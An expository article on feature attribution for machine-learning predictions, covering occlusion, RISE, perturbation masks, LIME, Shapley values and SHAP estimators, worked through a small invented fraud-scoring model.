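# Feature attribution: explaining a single prediction by the contributions of its input features

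## What is a feature attribution?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input and returns a number for each input feature, which should reflect how much that feature contributed to the output. Developers use these numbers to check whether a model relies on a spurious cue, and organisations use them to justify decisions to the people affected.

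Feature attribution is usually applied to a trained classifier, whose parameters are fixed. The classifier takes an input, such as an image or a row of a table, and computes one score for each class. A final step normally turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. An attribution explains one score, most often the logit of the class that the model chose. A feature is any unit of the input to which the attribution assigns its own number, such as a table column, a pixel, a region of an image, a word piece, or a sentence.

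*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the attribution of a prediction at an input x, relative to a baseline, or reference input, x′, as a vector (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of xi to the prediction. The definition does not specify what counts as a contribution, and much of the field's work consists of proposals for defining it. A method may run the model on altered copies of the input or take derivatives of the score, but it keeps the model's parameters fixed. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its description of the problem.

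The sign of a feature's contribution gives the direction in which the feature's value moved the score away from the point of comparison, and the size gives the distance, in the units of the score. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) begins with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model that treats the features as independent within each class, puts her chance of survival at 67%, while the prior probability for a passenger is 32%. Being female makes the only positive contribution. Travelling third class makes a negative contribution, and being an adult makes a small negative one.

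A feature attribution concerns a single input, while some quantities with similar names describe the model as a whole. A linear regression has one coefficient per feature, the same for every input, and analysts often read standardized coefficients as the features' importance to the model. For complex models, one global measure is permutation importance, which Molnar describes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*. It shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and records how much the model's error grows. The result is an average over many inputs and requires the true labels, which an attribution does not need. Distance from home, for example, might matter a great deal to a fraud model over a million payments but contribute nothing to its prediction for a payment made near home.

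Zhang and colleagues compare feature attribution with two related approaches that share its vocabulary and many of its techniques. Data attribution credits the output to training examples, for instance by retraining the model without one example and measuring how the output changes. Component attribution credits it to internal parts of the network, such as neurons or layers. For a flagged payment, feature attribution would credit the distance from home, data attribution an old fraud case, and component attribution a group of neurons. "Explanation" is a much broader term than any of these. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count rules, similar examples and counterfactuals (descriptions of what would have had to differ for another outcome) as explanations, and reserve "attribution" for splitting a single prediction into per-feature amounts.

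### The linear case and completeness

For linear models there is little to argue about. Suppose the score is

f(x) = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn

and r is the reference input. The contribution of feature i is then

φi = wi·(xi − ri),

its weight times the difference between its value and its reference value. The constant b receives nothing, since it is the same at both inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, take each feature's average as its reference value and call the result its situational importance, a term they borrow from earlier work. Their example is f = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that both averages are 0. At x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 1/3 the contributions are +1 and −1. The score is 4, which is also the average score. Someone who looked only at the score would think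 the input unremarkable, while the attribution shows two effects of equal size cancelling out.

This case is easy because the features do not interact. Moving x1 from its reference value to its actual value changes the score by the same amount whatever values the other features have, so it doesn't matter whether x1 is moved first, last or in small steps.

A positive contribution means that the feature's current value raises the score compared with the reference value, but it doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the score further. For example, if x2 were −1/3 in the same model, its contribution would be +1, although increasing x2 would still lower the score. Molnar gives the same warning for complex models in the chapter *Shapley Values*, and recommends plotting the prediction against the feature alongside the attribution.

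Adding up the linear contributions gives

φ1 + … + φn = f(x) − f(r).

The attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the reference. This property is called completeness, or efficiency in game theory and local accuracy in some machine-learning papers. In an example from Molnar's chapter, a model prices a flat at €300,000, while the average prediction is €310,000. A nearby park contributes €30,000, the floor area €10,000, the second-floor location nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000. These add up to −€10,000, the difference between the two prices. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as an insurer does in setting a premium, and not just to pick the top class.

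Completeness is a weak condition on its own, however, because it fixes only the sum of the contributions, not how that sum is divided among the features. Attributing the entire −€10,000 to the second-floor location would also satisfy it. In a linear model, the weights determine the division, but most models that need explaining are not linear.

### A fraud score with three inputs

A small invented model is enough to show the difficulty. A bank scores card payments for fraud with

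f = 2·x1 + 6·x2²·x3,

where x1 is the size of the payment, x2 the number of recent payments on the card and x3 the distance from the cardholder's home, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank flags every payment that scores above 4. The payment to be explained is at the top of all three scales, (1, 1, 1), and scores 8. The reference input is (0, 0, 0), a tiny payment at home on a quiet card, and scores 0. A complete attribution therefore consists of three numbers that add up to 8.

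Payment size enters only through the linear term 2·x1, so it receives 2. The linear rule can't divide the remaining 6 points between x2 and x3, because they come from the joint term. Starting from the reference, raising either feature alone to 1 adds nothing, because the other is still 0. Raising the other as well adds all 6 points. Starting from the payment, lowering either feature to 0 removes all 6.

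We could introduce x2 and then x3, which credits x3 with all 6 points, or reverse the order, which credits x2 with all 6. An even split of 3 and 3 is appealing because neither feature adds to the score alone. But x2 is squared in the formula, so near the payment being explained, a small drop in x2 lowers the score about twice as much as an equal drop in x3, which seems like a reason to give x2 more than half. All of these divisions satisfy completeness. A joint effect like this is called an interaction, and the formula for f doesn't assign it to either feature.

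The problem also arises with ordinary formulas. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the score min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs, which rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the score's slopes along the straight line from the reference to the input. On that line x1 is always the smaller value, so only x1 affects the score, and it receives the full 1. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's added contribution over all the orders in which the features could be introduced, gives 1/2 to each. Although Integrated Gradients is their own method, Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

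### What to settle before computing anything

Some of the apparent disagreement between attributions arises because people are asking about different things, not because they divide joint effects differently. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Its first items cover the score, the features and the reference, all of which the analyst has to fix before choosing a method.

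An attribution depends on which score it explains. The score can be for any class, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out that for the Titanic passenger, one could equally explain the score for not surviving. The choice between a logit and a probability also changes the answer. Suppose a model's logit is 2·x1 + 2·x2, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Each feature contributes 2 to the logit. But the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 when one feature is added and from 0.88 to 0.98 when the other is added, so whichever feature is added first appears to contribute nearly four times as much. This happens because converting the logit to a probability introduces an interaction between the features.

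The choice of units can even remove the division problem. If the bank treats recent payments and distance from home as one feature, called unusual activity, that feature receives 6 and there is nothing left to divide. However, the attribution no longer distinguishes between the two. The same choice arises in images, between single pixels and whole regions, and in text, between word pieces, words and sentences. Sarpong and Commey warn against comparing attributions over different units unless the study states how the smaller units map onto the larger ones.

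The attribution also depends on the reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a reference by noting that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. But the absence of a cause can be defined in more than one way. Suppose the cardholder is a shopkeeper who makes many payments every day. A sensible reference might then be (0, 1, 0), a tiny payment at home on a busy card. Its score is also 0, so the difference to explain is still 8. But x2 is now 1 in both inputs, and with x2 fixed at 1 the score reduces to 2·x1 + 6·x3, which is linear. The attribution is 2 for size, 0 for recent payments and 6 for distance. Recent payments could receive up to 6 points under the earlier reference but receive none under this one, although the model, the payment and its score are unchanged.

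Sarpong and Commey use the product x1·x2 at (1, 1) to show that an attribution depends on the reference input. Integrated Gradients attributes 1/2 to each feature when the reference is (0, 0), but 0 to x1 and 1 to x2 when it is (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey consider both answers valid, each for its own comparison. The same happens with real data. In *Shapley Values*, Molnar explains why a model gave a male Adélie penguin only a 21% probability of being female. When he compared the bird with other Adélies instead of with penguins of all species, the explanation changed, and body weight became the reason for the low probability.

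### Where the methods came from

General methods for explaining single predictions by feature contributions had been published by 2008, when Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and, separately, Lemaire and colleagues described versions that vary one feature at a time and average the change in the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argued in 2010 that this approach fails when features are redundant. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so both values would receive zero credit even though the result depends on them. They instead examined every subset of the features and divided the effects using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953 as a rule for dividing the gains of cooperation among players. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with introducing this idea to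 the explanation of single predictions. Because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, the 2010 paper also provided a sampling approximation to reduce the computation.

In computer vision, Simonyan and colleagues in 2013 used the gradient of a class's output with respect to each pixel as that pixel's attribution. They displayed the attributions as a saliency map, a heat map over the image. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with grey squares and measured the change in the prediction. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on variants of one input and takes each feature's contribution from that model's coefficients.

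By then there were enough methods for people to ask how they were related. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended Štrumbelj and Kononenko's approach to cover a range of other methods. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction with a model of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature present. It proposed Shapley values for choosing these numbers, under the name SHAP.

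Integrated Gradients appeared in the same year and has similar origins. Sundararajan and colleagues note that economists had long used the same formula to divide a project's cost among participants with different demands, following 1974 work by Aumann and Shapley.

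## How much does the score change when features are removed?

The most direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove the feature, run the model again and record how far the score falls. A trained model needs a value for every input, so removing a feature means replacing its value with an uninformative one, such as grey for a patch of an image. Choosing the replacement raises its own problems. In the fraud example, a removed feature takes its reference value, 0.

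### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion removes a single feature and leaves the rest in place. The contribution of feature i is

φi = f(x) − f(x with xi replaced by ri).

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid their grey square across images to test whether a classifier recognises the object itself or relies on its surroundings. They recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped significantly when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the classifier's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

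The map depends on the size of the square. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and reports 35 as a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. Covering some regions raised the score, possibly because they contained evidence for a competing class.

In the fraud example, removing payment size lowers the score by 2, and removing either recent payments or distance lowers it by 6. The occlusion attribution is therefore (2, 6, 6), which adds up to 14, although there are only 8 points to explain. Occlusion counts the joint term twice because removing either of its features makes the whole term disappear.

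Each number still correctly measures how much the score changes when that feature alone is removed. The payment would have stayed below the bank's threshold if the card had had little recent activity, and also if the cardholder had been at home. But the numbers can't be read as shares of the score.

The opposite failure occurs when features are redundant, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1". Suppose the score is 6·max(x2, x3), so either a busy card or a distant payment is enough to raise the alarm. When both features are 1, the score is 6, and removing either one leaves it unchanged. Occlusion therefore gives each feature 0, although removing both would lower the score to 0. A photograph of two dogs could produce the same result, since the classifier can still recognise a dog when one is covered.

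Both failures occur because occlusion, as Sarpong and Commey point out, measures a feature's effect only when all the other features are present. A method has to remove several features at once to detect joint effects and redundancy.

### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove parts of an image in random combinations. They multiply the image by a random mask, which dims some regions to black, and record the classifier's score for the masked image. After thousands of masks, the importance of a pixel is the average score over the masks that keep it:

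importance of pixel i = E[ f(masked image) | pixel i is kept ].

To make each mask, RISE draws a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crops it at a random offset. Masking every pixel independently would not work well, because a 224 by 224 pixel image has 2^50,176 possible masks and small scattered changes can shift a classifier's output considerably.

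In one photograph of several sheep, the classifier also detected a cow. RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

The fraud model has only eight masks, so the averages can be exact.

| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| size | 2 |
| recent payments | 0 |
| distance | 0 |
| size, recent payments | 2 |
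| size, distance | 2 |
| recent payments, distance | 6 |
| all three | 8 |

The average score is 3.5 over the four masks that keep size, 4 over those that keep recent payments, and 4 over those that keep distance, so the attribution is (3.5, 4, 4). These values rank the features but are not amounts added to the score, since even a feature the model ignored would receive 2.5, the average over all eight masks. With the score 6·max(x2, x3), x2 and x3 each receive 6 against an overall average of 4.5, so random masks detect the redundant features that occlusion misses.

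With a real image, RISE can only sample the masks. Petsiuk and colleagues report that this sometimes makes its maps noisy, especially when the objects in the picture differ in size.

### Searching for the smallest region

Another approach is to search for a single informative mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let each pixel's mask value vary between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and define two optimisation problems. The "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse, by minimising

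λ·(amount removed) + f(masked image).

The "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high, by minimising

λ·(amount kept) − f(masked image).

The constant λ sets the weight given to the region's size. Gradient descent adjusts the mask while the model stays fixed, so the search, unlike occlusion and RISE, needs the model's gradients.

The two games can select different features. For the flagged payment, removing either recent payments or distance alone lowers the score to 2 and clears the flag, so the smallest deletion is a single feature, with no reason to prefer one to the other. Keeping the flag requires both features, which together score 6. For 6·max(x2, x3), either feature alone keeps the flag, and clearing it requires removing both.

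Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call the two results the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region. In their photograph of seals, the sufficient region was so small that they thought even a person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier was over 90% confident. They therefore look for one mask that meets both aims, using an objective that rewards a high class probability inside the region and a low one outside it, and penalises large or ragged regions.

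Learned masks can expose a model's shortcuts. Fong and Vedaldi learned a mask for an image that a classifier labelled "chocolate sauce", and the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. They edited the picture by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. Spoons appeared to be more common than jars in the chocolate-sauce images of ImageNet, the dataset of labelled photographs the classifier was trained on.

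However, an optimiser can lower the score without hiding anything relevant. Some of Fong and Vedaldi's early masks added swirls along the rim of a cup, or sharp artefacts in the sky beside a pole that the mask was supposed to delete. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi compute the mask at low resolution, penalise abrupt changes in it and shift it by a few random pixels during the search. A later method, Extremal Perturbations, fixes the area of the region in advance. Sarpong and Commey say this removes the dependence on λ.

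### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also runs the model on randomly masked inputs, but summarises the results with a linear model, called a surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following procedure:

1. Choose units that a person can understand, such as words in a text or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image.
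2. Draw random masks that specify which units to keep.
3. Build the masked input for each mask and run the model on it.
4. Give each masked input z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is the kernel width.
5. Select at most K units with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and fit a linear model g to the scores using only those units.
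6. Return the coefficients of g as the attribution.

The fit in step 5 minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))².

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction exposed a problem that accuracy alone would not have shown. The words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" had high weights, though they have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

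Suppose LIME explains the fraud score using all eight masks with equal weights, and keeps all three features. Each coefficient is then the average score with the feature minus the average score without it. For recent payments, this is 4 − 1 = 3. The coefficients are (2, 3, 3) and the intercept is −1.5.

The surrogate therefore predicts −1.5 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 6.5 for a payment that the model scores at 8. For recent payments alone, it predicts 1.5, while the model gives 0. A sum of separate contributions can't reproduce an effect that appears only when two features are both present, so the regression spreads the error over all the masks. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the result to the user. The choice of units also limits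 what the surrogate can explain. For example, the presence or absence of individual superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

LIME and RISE are closely related. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. With a very wide kernel, the coefficient of unit i is

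2·( E[f | unit i is kept] − E[f] ).

The first average is the RISE importance if both methods use the same masks and keep each unit with probability 1/2. For recent payments, the formula gives 2·(4 − 2.5) = 3, as before. Because the overall average is subtracted, a feature that the model ignores now receives 0.

### How much LIME's answer depends on its settings

The coefficients (2, 3, 3) happen to add up to 8, but this depends on the equal weights. If each removed feature instead halves a mask's weight, the coefficients become (2, 4, 4), which add up to 10, and the surrogate's prediction for the payment improves to about 7.3. This weighting is simpler than LIME's own kernel but has the same purpose, to favour masks close to the original input. As the weights concentrate further on the masks that remove at most one feature, the coefficients approach (2, 6, 6), the occlusion result. Sarpong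 and Commey note that one weighting of the masks produces Shapley values, but LIME's exponential kernel is a different weighting.

Payment size receives 2 under all of these weightings because it doesn't interact with any other feature. Similarly, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that widening the kernel hardly changes the explanations of linear models. Kernel width matters most for nonlinear models, which are harder to understand without an explanation.

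When LIME uses a limited sample and a very narrow kernel, only samples almost identical to the input keep any weight, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Explaining the Explainer*. The units hardly vary among these samples, so the surrogate becomes a constant. A very wide kernel makes the surrogate fit the model globally, which fails if the model is complicated. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, tested narrow and wide kernels on a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero, and moving from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. They also found no justification for the default width.

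LIME also draws new samples each time, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because it weights samples by their proximity to the input. In repeated runs reported in *OptiLIME* (2020), wider kernels made the coefficients more stable but worsened the surrogate's fit. Choosing the kernel width that gives the most repeatable explanations may therefore produce a surrogate that describes the model poorly near the input.

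More samples reduce the noise, though the theoretical guarantee is weak. The number of samples required in Garreau and Mardaoui's proof grows with d⁷·e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the kernel width. At the default ν = 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. The proof gives only an upper bound on the number needed, and in their experiments on a handwritten digit, 1,000 samples gave coefficients close to the predicted ones.

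The coefficients depend on the choice of units, however many samples are drawn. Garreau and Mardaoui study a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel receives a coefficient of about 1. If the shape is split over p superpixels, each receives about 1/2^(p−1), or 1/2 for two superpixels and 1/16 for five. The total for five is therefore about 5/16 instead of 1, although the detector and the image are the same.

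Superpixel boundaries can change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise can alter them enough to change which areas LIME marks as relevant, and proposes letting users draw the regions by hand. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compares segmentation algorithms on malaria images and finds LIME's default, quickshift, the least suitable. The best algorithm for malaria images may not be the best for other kinds of images.

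For tables, LIME by default divides each column into four bins, and its unit is whether a value falls in the same bin as the input's value. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the model's slopes, but also that a poor choice of parameters can leave an important feature out of the explanation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives an example where using five bins instead of four moves every LIME coefficient for a linear model close to zero.

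This can happen when an input is near the middle of a column's range. Suppose the column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, where values average 2.5. Values in the other bins average about −0.8, and LIME detects the difference. With five bins, the input falls in the bin from −2 to 2, and values average 0 both in that bin and across the others. Being in the input's bin then makes no difference to the average score, however steep the model's slope.

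### How many model runs each method needs

Occlusion needs one run per feature and one for the intact input, so the fraud example takes four. Removing every combination of features is possible with three features but not with many. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default number of superpixels as 50, which allows about 10¹⁵ masks. The methods therefore sample masks or search among them. They require the following amounts of computation for a single image.

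| Method | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 441 runs, for a 64-pixel square moved in steps of 8 across a 224-pixel image |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 runs, depending on the classifier |
| LIME | 1,000 runs by default, 5,000 in early experiments |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 300 gradient steps |
| Dabkowski and Gal's mask | one run of a separate masking network |

The time per run matters as much as the number of runs. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest with 1,000 trees, but about 10 minutes for one by Inception, a large image classifier.

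Dabkowski and Gal avoid most of this computation by training a second network to predict the mask. After training on 250,000 images, it can process more than a hundred images per second without running the classifier. At first the network always masked the dominant object, whatever class it was given. They fixed this by giving it a false class in 30% of the training cases and rewarding an empty mask. Sarpong and Commey caution that such a network is itself a model that needs to be validated.

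## How is credit divided among features that act together?

Occlusion, RISE and LIME all use the scores of masked inputs, but none of them guarantees that the attributions add up to the 8 points to be explained. The Shapley value provides that guarantee. It treats the problem as one of order, based on which feature came first and which came later and completed the joint effect.

### Averaging over orders

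One way to divide the credit is to start from the reference input, add the features one at a time, and credit each with the resulting change in the score. Payment size receives 2 in every order, and the 6 points of the joint term go to whichever of recent payments and distance is added later. Each is added later in three of the six possible orders, so the average credits are 2 for payment size, 3 for recent payments and 3 for distance, which add up to 8.

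To write this as a formula, let v(S) be the model's score when only the features in the set S are known. The rule that assigns a score to every such set is the value function. In the fraud example unknown features take the value 0, so v is simply the table of eight masks. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, write the Shapley value of feature i as

φi = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ],

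where the sum runs over all n! orders of the n features and P is the set of features that precede i. Many orders share the same P, and grouping them gives the more common form

φi = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The factorials count the ways of arranging the features before i and those after it. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. Recent payments add 6 points to {distance} and to {size, distance}, and nothing to the other two sets, so their value is 6/6 + 6/3 = 3.

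The same average splits credit between redundant features. With the score 6·max(x2, x3), whichever feature comes first receives 6 and the other receives 0, so each receives 3 on average, whereas occlusion gave both 0.

The exponent on x2 doesn't affect any of these results, because every mask sets x2 to 0 or 1 and squaring changes neither number. It does affect the attributions from Integrated Gradients, which in effect introduces all the features together in tiny steps.

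### Four axioms and one solution

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties, as Shapley proved in 1953:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them receive the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives 0.
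- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attribution is the same weighted sum of their attributions.

The proof breaks the value function into simple pieces. For a set of features T, the unanimity game u_T equals 1 when every feature in T is known and 0 otherwise. Any value function is a constant plus a weighted sum of unanimity games,

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ α_T·u_T(S),

and there is only one way to choose the weights. For a single feature, α is what it adds alone. For a pair, it is what the two add together beyond what they add separately, and so on for larger sets. The fraud score is 2·u for {size} plus 6·u for {recent payments, distance}.

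Now take one piece, α_T·u_T. Features outside T never change it, so by the null player axiom they receive 0. Features inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they receive equal amounts. By efficiency these amounts add up to α_T, which leaves α_T/|T| for each. Linearity then allows the pieces to be added, and the attribution of feature i has to be

φi = Σ α_T / |T|, over all sets T that contain i.

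At most one rule can therefore satisfy all four axioms, and the average over orders does satisfy them. In any single order, for example, the credits add up to the total change in the score, so the averaged credits do too. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula above for computation. The formula is also the plainest description of the Shapley value, which divides every joint effect equally among the features involved in it.

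### How well the axioms fit a model

Shapley wrote his requirements for players who share a payoff, and it isn't obvious that they suit a model. Efficiency has a clear meaning when people use the score as an amount. The null player axiom, which gives no credit to a feature that adds nothing, is also clear, but "adds nothing" means that the feature never changes the value function's output. If the value function fills in unknown features from correlated ones, a feature that the model ignores can still receive credit.

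Symmetry seems natural when two features are interchangeable in the masks. To test this, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 online participants a decision tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, against an average risk of 20, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. Some participants gave more to fever, which the tree checks first, and fewer gave more to cough. This small study of one small tree shows only that equal division is intuitive in that case.

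Linearity is the most debatable of the four. It is clearly useful for a model that is itself a sum, such as an ensemble of trees. Otherwise, people seldom need to add the scores of two models, and it is hard to say why an explanation should respect the addition. Linearity also stops applying once a threshold turns the score into a decision. If the explained output is 1 when the bank flags the payment and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are (0, 1/2, 1/2). Payment size contributes a quarter of the score but nothing to the flag, because the payment is flagged with or without it.

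The proof that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying its axioms relies heavily on linearity. Consider the score 4·x2 + 1·x3 + 5·x2·x3 at x2 = x3 = 1. The Shapley value splits the joint 5 points equally and returns 6.5 and 3.5. Another rule splits them in proportion to what each feature adds alone, which gives 8 and 2, and splits them equally only when neither adds anything alone. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, so only linearity excludes it.

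The Shapley value can also be derived without assuming linearity. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* relies on a 1985 result by Young and replaces linearity with consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before. The proportional rule violates consistency, because raising the coefficient of x3 from 1 to 4 lowers x2's attribution from 8 to 6.5 even though x2 adds the same amount as before.

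Consistency is easier to defend for a model than linearity, but some methods in use violate it. The Saabas method for decision trees follows the input down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average prediction. In the fever tree, it gives fever 20 points and cough 40. Lundberg and colleagues considered a second tree, which adds 10 points of risk for any patient with a cough and therefore checks cough first. Cough now matters more, but its attribution falls from 40 to 25 because Saabas credits features only in the order of the splits. The Shapley value of cough rises from 30 to 35.

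Anyone who accepts efficiency, symmetry and the principle that a feature's attribution should depend only on what it adds to each set of features is committed to the Shapley value. Someone might reject that principle because they think a feature with a strong effect of its own deserves more of a joint effect. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

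### What SHAP added

Shapley regression values, an older approach, withheld features by retraining the model on every subset of the features, which took a lot of computation. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's earlier work had already avoided this retraining by keeping one trained model and averaging its output over values of the missing features drawn from the training data.

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee mainly connected this work with the other attribution methods and made Shapley values easier to compute. By the uniqueness result, any of the six methods they unified, including LIME, must violate completeness or consistency if it doesn't return Shapley values. For example, LIME with equal weights predicted 6.5 for a payment that scores 8. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, though in practice its estimators usually treat the features as independent. Lundberg and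 Lee also proposed KernelSHAP, a new estimator that works for any model, and faster methods for particular functions. One of these handles the maximum of n inputs in time proportional to n² instead of n·2^n.

The uniqueness holds only for a fixed value function. Two analysts can compute different SHAP values for the same prediction if they treat the unknown features differently.

### Estimating the values from a sample of masks

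Calculating the credit exactly from the definition requires scoring every mask, which takes 8 runs for the fraud model, about a million for a model with 20 features and about 10¹⁸ for one with 60.

Permutation sampling instead draws random orders, introduces the features one by one in each order, records what each feature adds, and averages the results. An order of n features needs n − 1 new model runs, since all orders share the empty and full masks. The estimates are correct on average and add up to the right total after any number of orders. Their typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the fraud example, recent payments add 0 or 6 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 3 and the typical error is 0.3 after 100 orders and 0.03 after 10,000. The estimate for payment size has no error because payment size always adds 2.

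KernelSHAP estimates all the values together through a regression. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the scores of masked inputs, but it weights a mask that keeps the set S by

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|)·|S|·(n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, so the linear model has to match the score exactly at both. With these weights and all the masks, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues credit the underlying theorem to work by Charnes and others in 1988.

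For the fraud model, the remaining six masks all have weight 1/3, and the regression returns (2, 3, 3) with a constant of 0. The weights become very uneven with more features. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has weight 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has about 1/70 of that. Unlike LIME's kernel, which gives high weight only to masks close to the full input, this kernel also gives high weight to masks that are almost empty.

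In practice KernelSHAP samples masks too. It usually needs fewer model runs than permutation sampling for the same accuracy, because each run helps to estimate every coefficient. Many implementations also run each sampled mask together with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the features the other removes. Researchers had long found that this pairing reduces the error, and Fumagalli and colleagues explain why. They write v as the sum of an even part, which is the same for a mask and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign:

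v_even(S) = [ v(S) + v(Sᶜ) ] / 2 and v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ] / 2.

A feature's contributions to the even part in an order and in its reverse cancel, so the even part drops out of the average and the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. Pairing separates the two parts, so even effects no longer distort the regression's estimate of the odd part. In the fraud model, an order and its reverse put recent payments before distance exactly once, so a single pair of orders already gives (2, 3, 3).

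Their own estimator, OddSHAP, fits a tree model to the sampled scores to find the largest joint effects, then includes only the odd ones in the regression. They compared it with permutation sampling and with LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP, allowing about 100 model runs per feature. The table gives the mean squared error on four of their eight tasks. The scores have different units, so errors are comparable only within a row.

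| Task | Features | Model runs | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 14 | 1,440 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000046 |
| Image classification | 16 | 1,705 | 0.00012 | 0.000035 | 0.000013 |
| Health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.000058 |
| Crime rates | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

All of these estimators choose their masks without using the scores already obtained. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a statistical model of the scores to choose each new pair of masks, picking the pair predicted to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Over 14 tasks with up to 111 features, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs, and sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many runs.

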